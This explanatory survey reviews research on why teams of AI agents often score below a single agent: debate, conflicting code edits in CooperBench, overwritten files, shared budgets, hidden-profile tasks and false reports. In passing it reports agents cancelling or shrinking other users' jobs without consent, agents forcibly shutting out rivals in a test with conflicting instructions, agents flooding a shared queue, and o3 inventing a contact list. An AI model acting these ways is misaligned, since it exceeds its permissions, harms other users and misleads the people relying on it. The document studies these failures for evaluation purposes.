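The team can solve questions that the lone agent gets wrong, even where it scores lower overall. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team got 72 questions right that the lone agent missed, and the lone agent got 124 right that the team missed, a net loss of 52 for the team. Both were right on 265 questions and both were wrong on 714. The difference between the averages is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can solve a particular problem at all.

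### When the solo agent sees everything

In the comparisons by Sun and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, the solo agent has an easier problem because it starts with all the information, while the team members have to find out what the others know. The loss reflects both the division of information and poor communication, so even a team that communicated well could do worse than the solo agent.

An experiment in *PACE* shows how much the calculated loss can depend on what the team is compared with. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates. All of them saw evidence for the wrong candidate, and each saw a different part of the evidence for the right one. After a debate, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time. One copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time, so the solo-minus-team formula gives a loss of 74 points. But when five copies with the evidence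 split the same way voted without talking, they were right only 7.7% of the time, so the debate gained more than 10 points compared with voting alone.

That gain is not good evidence that the agents informed one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a placebo debate, which replaced each agent's messages with messages about a different question. Agents scored 24.8% in the placebo debate, more than in the real one and about as much as guessing. The real messages may have lowered the score by repeating the name of the wrong candidate, whom most of the agents had favoured at the start. Like the pretend groups on the rope, this kind of placebo is useful because the agent appears to have partners but cannot learn anything from them.

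The right baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The solo agent with all the evidence is the better guide to individual capability because it has what it needs to do the task. A baseline of agents with partial evidence who don't talk is better for judging whether communication helped. It is also fairer when no agent could have all the information in practice, for example because the data are private.

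Giving a solo agent all the data can also hurt its performance. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the solo agent's success rate on the simplest tasks fell from 96.7% with two agents' worth of data to 20.0% with 100 agents' worth. A solo baseline with a very long input may itself understate what the agent could do if it worked through the data in pieces.

### Whose loss it is

All these formulas measure a team's loss, which can occur without any member doing worse, as when the *export* and *preview* features clashed. In a milder case from the rope experiments, real groups of six reached 78% of their potential, while people in pretend groups pulled at 86% of their solo strength. If members of the real groups tried as hard as people in the pretend groups, the 8-point difference was force they exerted at the wrong moment, and dividing the group's pull by six would understate each member's effort.

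Voting has a similar effect. If five agents are again each right 70% of the time and answer independently, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If they instead debate and always end up agreeing, and the shared answer is right 70% of the time, the team loses 14 points even though each agent is as accurate as before. The loss occurs because their errors are no longer independent, so a correct majority can't outvote a mistaken minority. In *PACE*, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B behaved partly like this in an ordinary debate in which all of them had the same information. They ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately.

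Choi and colleagues study a simplified model of debate in which each agent shifts its belief according to how many of the others gave each answer. They prove that, on average, an agent's belief in the correct answer neither rises nor falls. If real debates worked exactly like this, the loss of 0.031 compared with the vote would be no evidence of how well any one copy could answer the questions.

Members can also become less accurate individually. Suppose 70% of agents start with the right answer. In one round of debate, a tenth of those who are right switch to a wrong answer, and a fifth of those who are wrong switch to the right one. The share with the right answer falls by 7 points and rises by 6, ending at 69%. An evaluator can distinguish this from a loss of independence by recording each agent's answer before and after it reads the others' messages. The answer from before the debate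 also directly measures what that agent could do on its own.

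## Overwritten files, duplicated work and shared resources

Agents in a debate only exchange answers, but agents in a shared workspace also edit files, start programs and spend money, so one agent can spoil or block another's work. Researchers have studied this mostly with programming tasks, where automatic tests can check each agent's part as well as the combined program.

### CooperBench

Khatua and colleagues built CooperBench from 652 tasks, each of which involves adding two small features to one of 12 open-source code libraries. A feature requires changing about 52 lines on average, and in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict. Each agent in a pair builds one feature, while the agent in the solo baseline builds both.

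Khatua and colleagues tested five models, pairing each with a copy of itself. Their counts of solved tasks give these success rates:

| Model | Solo | Pair | Loss in points | Loss as share of solo rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 20 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 21 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 22 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 8 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 2 | 27% |
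| All five | 32% | 17% | 15 | 46% |

GPT-5 built both features in 48% of tasks when it worked alone, so its success rate on a single feature should be at least 48%. The pair's 28% success rate would therefore understate either agent's single-feature rate by at least 20 points.

Khatua and colleagues put the loss from working in pairs at 30% on average in their abstract, but at around 50% for the leading models in the text. The results support the second figure. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 together solved 858 tasks alone and 442 in pairs, which is 48% fewer. CooperBench's documentation also calculates the loss as a ratio. The 30% is harder to explain, because across all five models the success rate falls by 15 percentage points, which is 46% of the solo rate, or 41% if every difficulty level has equal weight.

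The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents can spare effort for coordination on easy tasks but not on harder ones. They rated difficulty by how many of the models solved a task alone, so the solo success rate on the hardest tasks is close to zero. A simpler explanation for the smaller loss on those tasks is that a pair can't score much lower.

In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each added agent brings another feature that has to work. If agents succeed independently, a 68.6% rate for two means each succeeds about 83% of the time, which implies 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The measured rates are well below that. One likely reason is that the number of pairs that can clash grows faster than the number of agents, from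 one pair with two agents to three with three and six with four. These tasks were also unusually easy, since the 68.6% starting rate is far above the benchmark's average, so the decline might differ on other tasks.

### Messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Some pairs in CooperBench spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which helped them avoid conflicting edits. A plain merge of the two GPT-5 agents' code passed the tests in 14% of tasks without messages and 20% with them. But when a plain merge fails, the evaluators try two other ways of combining the code, and this raised the pass rate to 28% both with and without messages. The messages had mostly helped the agents avoid conflicts that the evaluators' software could resolve anyway.

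Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in the first turn had merge conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for other pairs, and successful pairs named more specific line numbers and files. But one pair that had agreed on who would edit which lines still failed because the agents never discussed the values their code should use.

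Agents also ignored what their partners told them. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts closely and attributed 42% of them to one agent carrying on as if the other's work didn't exist, even though the other had clearly described it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article about the benchmark, quotes an agent warning its partner not to copy a section into its own version because the two versions would conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and then added it.

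### The comparison with human teams

Khatua and colleagues say this loss contrasts sharply with human teams, where adding people typically improves productivity. Stanford HAI says a human colleague would be unlikely to ignore such a warning, because doing so would damage trust. Both claims are plausible, but the experiments compare only language models, so they provide no evidence about how two human programmers would do on these tasks.

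The claim also mixes two standards. Human teams often produce more in total than one person, even though each member produces less. In Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments, eight people pulled about four times as hard as one. CooperBench gives the pair and the solo agent the same fixed job and counts only whether the result works. Software engineers have long been pessimistic about teams by that standard. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) quotes the engineer Frederick Brooks's warning that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks was writing about late projects, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

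A fair comparison with humans would put two programmers under CooperBench's rules. Each would write one feature, and they could exchange messages but not see each other's code. Their work would be merged once, and they couldn't repair it afterward. Programmers normally look at the merged program, run the tests and fix what broke, so a human pair under these rules might also do worse than one person.

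### Newer models on CooperBench

In a report on the full benchmark from CooperBench (2026), one agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 56% of tasks and a pair solved 51%, a loss of less than a tenth of the solo rate. The improvement may come from the newer model, but these pairs could also use Git, a program that tracks versions of code, to fetch each other's changes while they worked.

Fetching code introduced a new way to fail. In 32% of tasks, both agents ended up with identical code that contained only one of the two features. In 72% of the pairs' failures, no test ran because the combined code did not load or the changes could not be applied. The report concludes that the bottleneck was integration rather than implementation. A team in which a lead agent combined both features reached 61–62%. However, in a follow-up on a smaller set of tasks, also by CooperBench (2026), such a team was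 only 2 points ahead of a single agent, which is within the noise.

The benchmark itself understates what agents can do, because some of its tests are faulty. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the tests and found fault with 183 of the 652 tasks. In one, the description asks for two file formats and the tests require a third. In another, the tests accept only an error message whose exact wording the description never gives. Without these tasks, GPT-5.5's solo rate rises from 56% to 66% and the pair's from 51% to 59%. The faulty tests therefore lowered the solo score by 10 points, which is more than the gap between solo agents and pairs. Du and colleagues ran the audit while testing their own system, which had failed most of the tasks they removed, and that is a reason for caution about their system's score. However, GPT-5.5's pairs trail the solo agent by 5 to 7 points whether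 all the disputed tasks are removed, only the clearest cases or none.

The loss has not shrunk for every newer model. On 47 of the remaining tasks, one agent running Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 and a pair solved 13, a loss of half, as with the 2025 models. A pair required to follow rules about review and merging solved 28.

### Finished parts that do not fit together

CooperBench's scores do not show how often both agents did their own parts correctly. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests each part separately as well as the whole. Its tasks imitate two programmers who each send an agent to change the same program without knowing about the other. Some tasks are complementary, where the two parts must agree on a shared interface, such as the name of a function or the form of its output. In "contradictory" tasks,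 both agents need to change the same code, and simply combining their changes breaks it, although a joint solution exists.

With Claude Opus 4.8, one agent that received both requests solved 62% of the contradictory tasks and 86% of the complementary ones. Two agents that worked at the same time, unaware of each other, solved 16% and 57%. Telling each agent that the other existed raised these rates to 26% and 60%, but neither gain was statistically significant.

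In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's part passed its own tests and only the combination failed. This figure covers all versions of the experiment in which agents worked in parallel. If it also holds for the unaware pairs, both agents finished their own parts in about 65% of tasks (the 16% in which the pair succeeded, plus 58% of the other 84%). That is close to the solo agent's 62%, so almost all of the drop in the team result would have come from combining the parts.

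Another version gave the agents the tests to debug against. The solo agent then solved 98% of the contradictory tasks, while the parallel pair solved 38%. The model evidently has the programming skill, since it nearly always passes both sets of tests when it has all the information.

As with *export* and *preview*, these clashes lower the team's result, but they make an agent look worse only if the evaluator judges it by the combined program. They can be hard to notice, because over half of the failures on complementary tasks occurred after the two sets of changes had merged without conflict. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) attributes these failures to stale information, because each agent builds on a version of the program that the other is changing.

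### Overwriting

Agents that edit the same files can destroy each other's work before anyone tests it. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents 20 small programming jobs, such as parts of a mathematics library. Some teams had their jobs assigned in advance, and others divided the jobs among themselves. In the self-organising teams, two agents sometimes wrote to a file at the same moment, and one version silently replaced the other. Agents also sometimes rewrote files that teammates had finished in earlier rounds, or started a job before another job it depended on was done. The self-organising teams had a median of 19 test failures during the work, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs.

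Taking turns prevents agents from writing at the same time, but the second agent can still replace the first one's work. When Mediratta and colleagues had two agents edit the same program one after the other, pairs running Opus 4.8 solved 54% of the contradictory tasks, compared with 16% when they worked in parallel. In 23% of these hand-offs, the second agent overwrote the first agent's code. The first agent's feature passed its tests in 37% of the runs with overwriting, compared with 73% of those without. The second agent's pass rate was about the same either way.

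Overwriting lowers the team's result, and it also lowers the first agent's apparent performance if the evaluator looks only at the final program. Two equally able agents would then get different scores because of the order in which they worked. Showing the second agent a record of earlier edits raised overwriting from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. The transcripts suggest that agents compared the earlier edits with their own instructions and mistook those edits for failed attempts at the same job.

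One remedy is to let agents claim files. In *AgentRoom* (2026), two agents share a workspace that merges their edits automatically, and each can claim a file, see what the other has claimed and announce progress. When two agents worked in parallel without coordination and a program merged their output, the result was worse than one agent's. With claims and announcements, the pair did better than one agent.

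Much of that advantage came from a weakness in the solo agent. On the hardest task, it wrote a single placeholder file and stopped in up to half of its runs, while pairs with a shared room rarely gave up. Those solo runs would understate what the agent can do when it keeps going, and the shared-workspace test would show more of its ability. The evidence is thin because the samples are small and a language model did much of the scoring. The project has also withdrawn an earlier claim of a nearly fourfold gain because of faults in the scoring and the software. The remaining claim is that a shared room makes agents more reliable, with no large rise in average quality.

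### Waiting for earlier steps

Even agents that never clash can hold each other up, because some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, sets the limit. If a fraction *p* of the work can proceed in parallel, *n* workers can finish it at most

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast as one worker. Mieczkowski and colleagues designed their jobs so that *p* was 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2. By the formula, five agents can then work at most 3.6, 1.7 or 1.2 times as fast as one.

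Their teams mostly stayed below these limits. Across all the experiments, the median speed-up was 1.36 for teams with assigned jobs. For self-organising teams it was 0.88, so a typical one took longer than a single agent. Self-organising teams sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which an agent used tokens and talked to teammates but completed nothing. Some agents were blocked because a teammate had chosen the same job, and others were still discussing who should do what. When jobs were assigned in advance, fast agents spent more time waiting for slow ones, but this was a smaller drawback.

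Waiting lowers each agent's visible performance even in a perfectly run team. If five agents finish a mostly sequential job 1.2 times as fast as one agent would, each completes on average less than a quarter of what it could have done alone in that time. Waiting hurts the team's result only if the test has a deadline or a limited budget, since idle agents still cost money. On the mostly sequential jobs, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average, for a speed-up of 1.13.

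### Copies of one model make the same choices

Copies of one model with similar instructions tend to do the same thing, whereas two people given the same open-ended job will often approach it differently. Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on an early version of its game-building test, and 18 of them named their first line of work "mvp-game-loop". Agents use such names to keep their work separate in a repository, so agents that choose the same one can end up mixing their changes or blocking each other.

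The agents' larger choices were also alike. Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, and over half chose to build a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Although the agents could have talked to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a writing workshop where agents could write about anything, several in separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

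A shared workspace does not create this similarity. The same 30 agents in 30 separate workspaces would probably choose the same names and projects, but each would get full credit for its work. Duplication makes a team produce less than it could by dividing the work. Only the agent whose copy the team discards appears to perform worse, and a transcript would still show that it could do the job.

The two causes of duplication need different remedies. Agents that start alike can be given different instructions or starting times. In a third of GPT-5.5's pairs on CooperBench, however, the agents had different features to build and ended up with identical code because they fetched each other's work.

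Similar choices do more damage when agents need the same limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system that could run only a limited number at once. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second, and together flooded the queue. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. The size of the loss is unknown because Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have handled with orderly requests. But rejected jobs lower the team's result and the visible performance of each agent whose job never ran, even if that agent prepared it well.

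### Running out of machine, money or appointments

A shared machine sometimes fails even when the agents behave reasonably. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes teams of about 100 agents on a single machine. More than half of these runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In a later team of 1,000 agents, which produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, each agent had its own small virtual machine and claimed tasks through a shared database.

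An overloaded machine lowers both the team's result and each agent's visible performance. This cause is one of the easiest to identify because system logs record when memory ran out. An evaluator who counted runs interrupted this way as agent failures would be measuring the limits of the hardware.

A limited budget is different, because the agents have to decide who gets what. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams with one agent per user to a single coordinator agent serving all the users, on requests that current models could handle individually. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run on a shared overnight token budget that was too small to run them all. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the value achievable under the best possible plan. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64% and a team whose agents could message each other scored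 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 32% and 12%.

Many agents stalled. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that took any action on the jobs fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. In a 16-agent Sonnet 5 team, that means about 14 agents had no record of having tried. Teams with more inactive agents tended to have lower scores, so stalling probably lowers both visible performance and the team result. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so these differences may not be due to team size alone.

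GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank another user's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Interference can therefore improve the team's result while making the agent whose jobs were cancelled look unsuccessful.

In the clinic scenarios, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving a routine appointment and rebooking that patient. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases and the coordinator in 84.3%. Some of the shortfall came from the agents' reluctance to move anyone. When each urgent patient explained everything in a single call, three quarters of the patients the Opus 5 team failed had been booked for a later day. After Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers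 such as relatives, and to book before ending a call, the team's success rate rose to 95.3%.

The agents were therefore capable of much more than their first score suggested. But the coordinator did not get the new instructions and might have improved with them too, so the experiment can't show how much of the original gap came from splitting the work among agents.

A third group of scenarios involved shared food orders and bookings, in which one user made an explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Depending on the model, 65–77% of team runs included an edit that went against the request. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it placed the order before the message entered its context window. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus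 5 runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check. So in many of the failures, the agent was able to honour the request but placed the order before reading it.

### Instructions that contradict each other

In the cases so far, a good joint outcome was possible. But Anthropic also told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, so they could not all carry out their instructions. The agents ran on the same model and at first did not know about one another. Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model and recorded whether one agent shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was never settled.

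Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In some of those truces, the agents compared how well their versions of the program performed, and the losers abandoned their own instructions.

The team result has no clear meaning here, because no final program could satisfy all three instructions. Visible performance falls for at least two of the three agents in every run, whatever their skill. An evaluator who counted completed moves might rank the models in the wrong order, because a run that ends by force can leave one agent's version in place, while a truce in which all three agents stop and ask a person to decide leaves no agent's version in place.

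## Unshared facts and unchecked claims

A team can also fail because each agent holds only some of the facts, even if no agent damages another's work. Suppose two agents must find an hour when four people can meet. Agent A has the calendars of Ana and Ben, who are both free at 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Agent B has the calendars of Carla, who is free at 2 and 3 p.m., and Dev, who is free at 10 a.m., 2 p.m. and 3 p.m. Anyone who saw all four calendars would choose 2 p.m., but the two agents can still get it wrong, even though they can talk to each other.

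### Four ways for a conversation to fail

Agent A begins, "Ana and Ben can make 10. Carla usually keeps her mornings free, so 10 should suit everyone." Neither agent has any information about Carla's habits, so agent A has made this up. It doesn't ask when Carla and Dev are free. Agent B replies that Dev can make 10 too. Neither agent lists all four people's free hours together. Agent A then proposes 10 a.m., and agent B accepts without checking Carla's calendar, which has been in its context window all along.

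The pairs that Sun and colleagues tested failed in the same four ways. They made ungrounded claims, left questions unasked, did not combine their views, and accepted answers without recomputing them. The researchers identified these failures by having a language model describe what went wrong in 700 failed conversations, then sorting the descriptions by theme. A language model also judged every conversation on each of the four points, and successful pairs did better than failed pairs on all four.

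The judge found at least two of the four faults in 67% of the failed conversations. It found none in another 13%, so these faults don't explain every failure. Four experts labelled 100 conversations, and their majority verdicts mostly matched the judge's, though the experts often disagreed about whether a claim was grounded.

Some of the real failures were as simple as the invented one. In a street-map routing task, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls, so it put walls where none existed. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the two agents agreed on a route that avoided walls that weren't there. In a maze task, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall at one position and then proposed a route through that position. It ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner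 had no chance to object.

### What splitting the facts cost

The 32 tasks fall into three families. Spatial tasks mostly involve finding a path through a maze or a map, relational tasks ask about networks such as family trees, and constraint tasks include schedules, seating plans and logic puzzles. Sun and colleagues ran each task 50 times per model and averaged the scores of 11 models:

| Task family | One agent, complete problem | One agent, both partial views | Pair, one view each |
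|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relational | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraint | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Pairs lost 28% of the solo score on average: 44% on spatial tasks, 24% on relational tasks and 15% on constraint tasks. Every model lost the most on spatial tasks and the least on constraint tasks. One likely reason for the larger spatial loss is that one wrong step spoils the rest of a path, while a mistake about one relative in a family tree affects only the questions about that relative.

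The middle column shows the results when a single agent received both partial views, in the same form as the pair received them, and had to combine them itself. It lost only 3–7% of the score it achieved with the complete problem. Depending on the family, 80–86% of the total loss appeared only when the two views went to separate agents, so combining the views was not the main difficulty.

Stronger models lost less of their score when they worked in pairs. GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and 0.93 in a pair, a loss of 6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.95 to 0.87, a loss of 8%. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score. On constraint tasks, pairs running Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher than the same model alone.

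The tasks were meant to be easy for one agent, so that any drop in performance would come from the conversation. They were easy for GPT-5, but GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.58 alone. When a pair of weak agents fails, the puzzle may have been too hard for them, so the comparison is weaker evidence about their teamwork.

### How much a prompt recovered

Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the agents' prompt, one for each fault. Agents had to cite a source for every figure, ask a specific question in their second message, and write out the combined facts before proposing an answer. Neither agent could end the conversation until the other had shown that it had recomputed the result. The first rule would have required agent A in the meeting example to mark its remark about Carla as an assumption and keep it out of the final answer.

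The instructions recovered 38% of the loss overall, with 53% on constraint tasks, 41% on relational tasks and 27% on spatial tasks. These figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 52% for the overall figure and 3% to 79% for relational tasks. The size of the gain is also unclear, because the average score rose by 0.079 in the main results but only about half as much, from 0.402 to 0.439, in an appendix covering 31 of the tasks.

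The rule about recomputing seems to have mattered most. Without it, the other three rules recovered only 10% of the loss. Leaving out the rule about combining facts made almost no difference, perhaps because an agent that has to recompute an answer must gather the facts anyway. Under the new rules, the agents sent fewer messages but wrote over 40% more text in total.

The instructions contain no facts about the puzzles and leave the model unchanged, so the performance they recovered reflects something the agents could already do but had not been doing. The rest of the loss may have the same cause, or the agents may be unable to work from half the facts, and this experiment can't distinguish the two.

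### More agents with smaller pieces

In the meeting example, each agent has only one partner. Liu and colleagues divided data among as many as 100 agents and grouped their 30 tasks into three levels by how much the agents need to communicate. On the simplest level, such as finding the largest number in the data, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. On the middle level, such as computing a running total, agents depend mainly on their neighbours. On the hardest level, such as sorting a long list, any agent may need data from any other.

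Teams of two agents running GPT-OSS-120B lost 15% of the solo success rate on the simplest level, 31% on the middle level and 49% on the hardest. Teams of fifty lost 46%, 80% and 100%.

The relative losses at fifty agents are so high partly because the solo scores were low. A single agent with all the data succeeded on only 30% of the middle-level tasks and 27% of the hardest ones, compared with 6% and zero for the teams. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so individual figures could easily be off by several points.

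Liu and colleagues classified the failures in about 300 runs. In 37% of the runs, an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. In 30%, the agents submitted different answers, and in 29%, an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly. Some runs had more than one of these problems. In one run, an agent contacted 28 of the 100 agents and submitted 208, when the right answer was 114. In another, an agent had all the data but submitted 619 instead of 620.

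The 208 resulted from a failure to ask for missing data, so it is weak evidence of whether the agent could do the calculation with all the data. The 619 is an ordinary arithmetic error that an agent might also make alone. An evaluator who assumed that every agent in a failed team could solve the task would therefore overestimate what individual agents can do.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate competently but cannot put together what they learn. They cite DeepSeek-V3.1 teams, which had a partial-credit score of 88% on the simplest level but a success rate of only 62%. On that level, an agent gets partial credit if its answer is within a tolerance of the right one. The gap therefore shows that many wrong answers were close, and a close answer can come from missing data as well as from bad arithmetic.

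### The hidden profile

The prompt in these tests told every agent that none of them had enough information to solve the task alone. Teams often aren't told this. Psychologists study this situation with a *hidden profile*, a decision in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight positive and four negative points, while candidate B had four of each. In one version, each student read only two of A's positive points and all four negative ones, but all four of B's positive points and only one negative one. B therefore looked better to every student, although the group together had the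 full description of both candidates.

When every member read all the facts about the candidates, groups chose candidate A 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Stasser and Titus found that when the facts were divided among members, groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start. Discussion tended to preserve the students' impressions of the candidates, though it could have corrected them.

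Their explanation begins with simple probability. Suppose each member mentions any given fact with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. A fact that only one person knows then comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all four know comes up unless all of them leave it out, which gives a probability of

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

Facts that everyone already knows therefore dominate the discussion even if nobody is hiding anything. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one.

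Later experiments confirmed the effect. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, in which groups whose members each had only some of the facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members had all of them.

### Language models with hidden profiles

Groups of AI agents make the same mistake. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents must decide where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

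Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The four facts are that the river's water level is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire is blocking the truck. The first two together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. North Hill is the right choice because people can still drive there. An agent that knows only that the river is high has no obvious reason to think that fact is decisive, so it may never share it.

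Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best groups ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and reached 67%, which was 31 percentage points below the same model alone.

The solo score is high partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved when given all the facts and usually missed when given only its own share of them. But they chose the tasks before any discussion took place, so the selection doesn't explain why talking helped so little.

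People pooled what they knew somewhat better than GPT-4.1 did. On three of the tasks, human participants chose correctly 13% of the time before discussion, 39% afterwards and 60% when they had all the facts from the start. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 1%, 23% and 73%. Discussion closed about half of the gap between the first and last of these figures for people and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 was better at the tasks when it had all the facts.

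Anthropic ran a similar test in 2026 with newer models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in areas such as hiring, investment and buying property, and each model took part in 400 episodes. In groups running Claude Mythos 5, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17–36% of the time, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly close to 100% of the time.

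A group that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would be right half the time. Most of these groups did worse than that because the facts they shared favored the wrong option. The agents drew a sensible conclusion from the facts they had discussed, so an evaluator would be wrong to take a score of 17% as a sign of poor reasoning.

The findings conflict on whether better models solve the problem. Anthropic found that scores rose with a model's general ability, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its solo accuracy reliably predicted how well it would do in a group. GPT-5, set to reason as little as possible, scored 75 points lower in a group than alone. Anthropic compared only its own Claude models, whereas Li and colleagues compared four families, so differences in how companies train their models could have hidden any benefit of greater ability in the latter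 study.

Adding agents doesn't reliably help either. In HiddenBench, discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than 1 point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a game in which each agent sees one small part of a flag and the group must name the country. Accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then fell. In one example, a group of 64 split between the right answer and a rival one because the extra agents had added support for both.

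### Getting the facts into the open

Li and colleagues made every agent reveal all its information in the first round to test whether agents failed to share the facts or failed to use them. On 18 tasks, scores rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups, so the agents could evidently use the facts once they had them.

General instructions were less effective. On a different set of three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that they might know different things raised accuracy from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Agents that have to choose what to say still leave things out. A fixed routine worked better, with GPT-4.1 groups reaching 80% on the 18 tasks. In each of two rounds, every agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the favourite option might be wrong.

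Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, added a controller that decides at each turn which agent speaks and what to ask it for. It might ask the agent that has spoken least for a new fact, or ask a dissenter to explain its view. The controller neither supplies evidence nor answers the question. Average accuracy on HiddenBench across 12 models was 26% when agents took turns in a fixed order and 83% with the best controller.

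That was also 13 points higher than the score of agents that had all the facts and didn't discuss them. Babu and colleagues suggest that facts are easier to use when they arrive in stages. The controlled groups' extra computation could also explain some of the advantage, since they used far more of it to try out several possible requests before committing to one. The comparison is also rough because the controlled groups' scores probably come from a subset of the 65 tasks, as they are all multiples of 1/45.

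Even so, the models and the facts were the same with and without the controller. DeepSeek-V4-Pro groups scored 43% when they took turns and 100% with the best controller. Anyone who saw only the turn-taking score would badly underestimate what the model could do with those facts.

### Believing a false report

Getting every agent to speak up creates another danger if some of what they say is false. Anthropic tested this with one listening agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripts rather than models. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts relevant to the decision, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

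The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could catch the liar. If one scout says the northern road is fast and two others say it is slow, something is wrong with the first report. After a few such contradictions, a careful listener would stop relying on that scout. Anthropic compared the agents with a policy that averages all the reports and one that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it.

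As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the careful policy. Agents in the AI Village also relied on a false claim when they searched for a contact list that o3 had invented.

The scouts follow a script, so no partner can overwrite the listener's work or fail to answer it. This makes the test a fairly clean measure of one agent's ability to spot a bad source. The listener can still score badly because it reasons poorly about routes, but a run with only truthful scouts would reveal that.

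### Why more trust does not solve both problems

In a hidden profile, the group should often believe the one member who brings up an unfamiliar fact, while in the scout test, the listener should often disbelieve the one source that disagrees with the rest. Anthropic points out that making agents generally more trusting or more sceptical would therefore improve one result and worsen the other.

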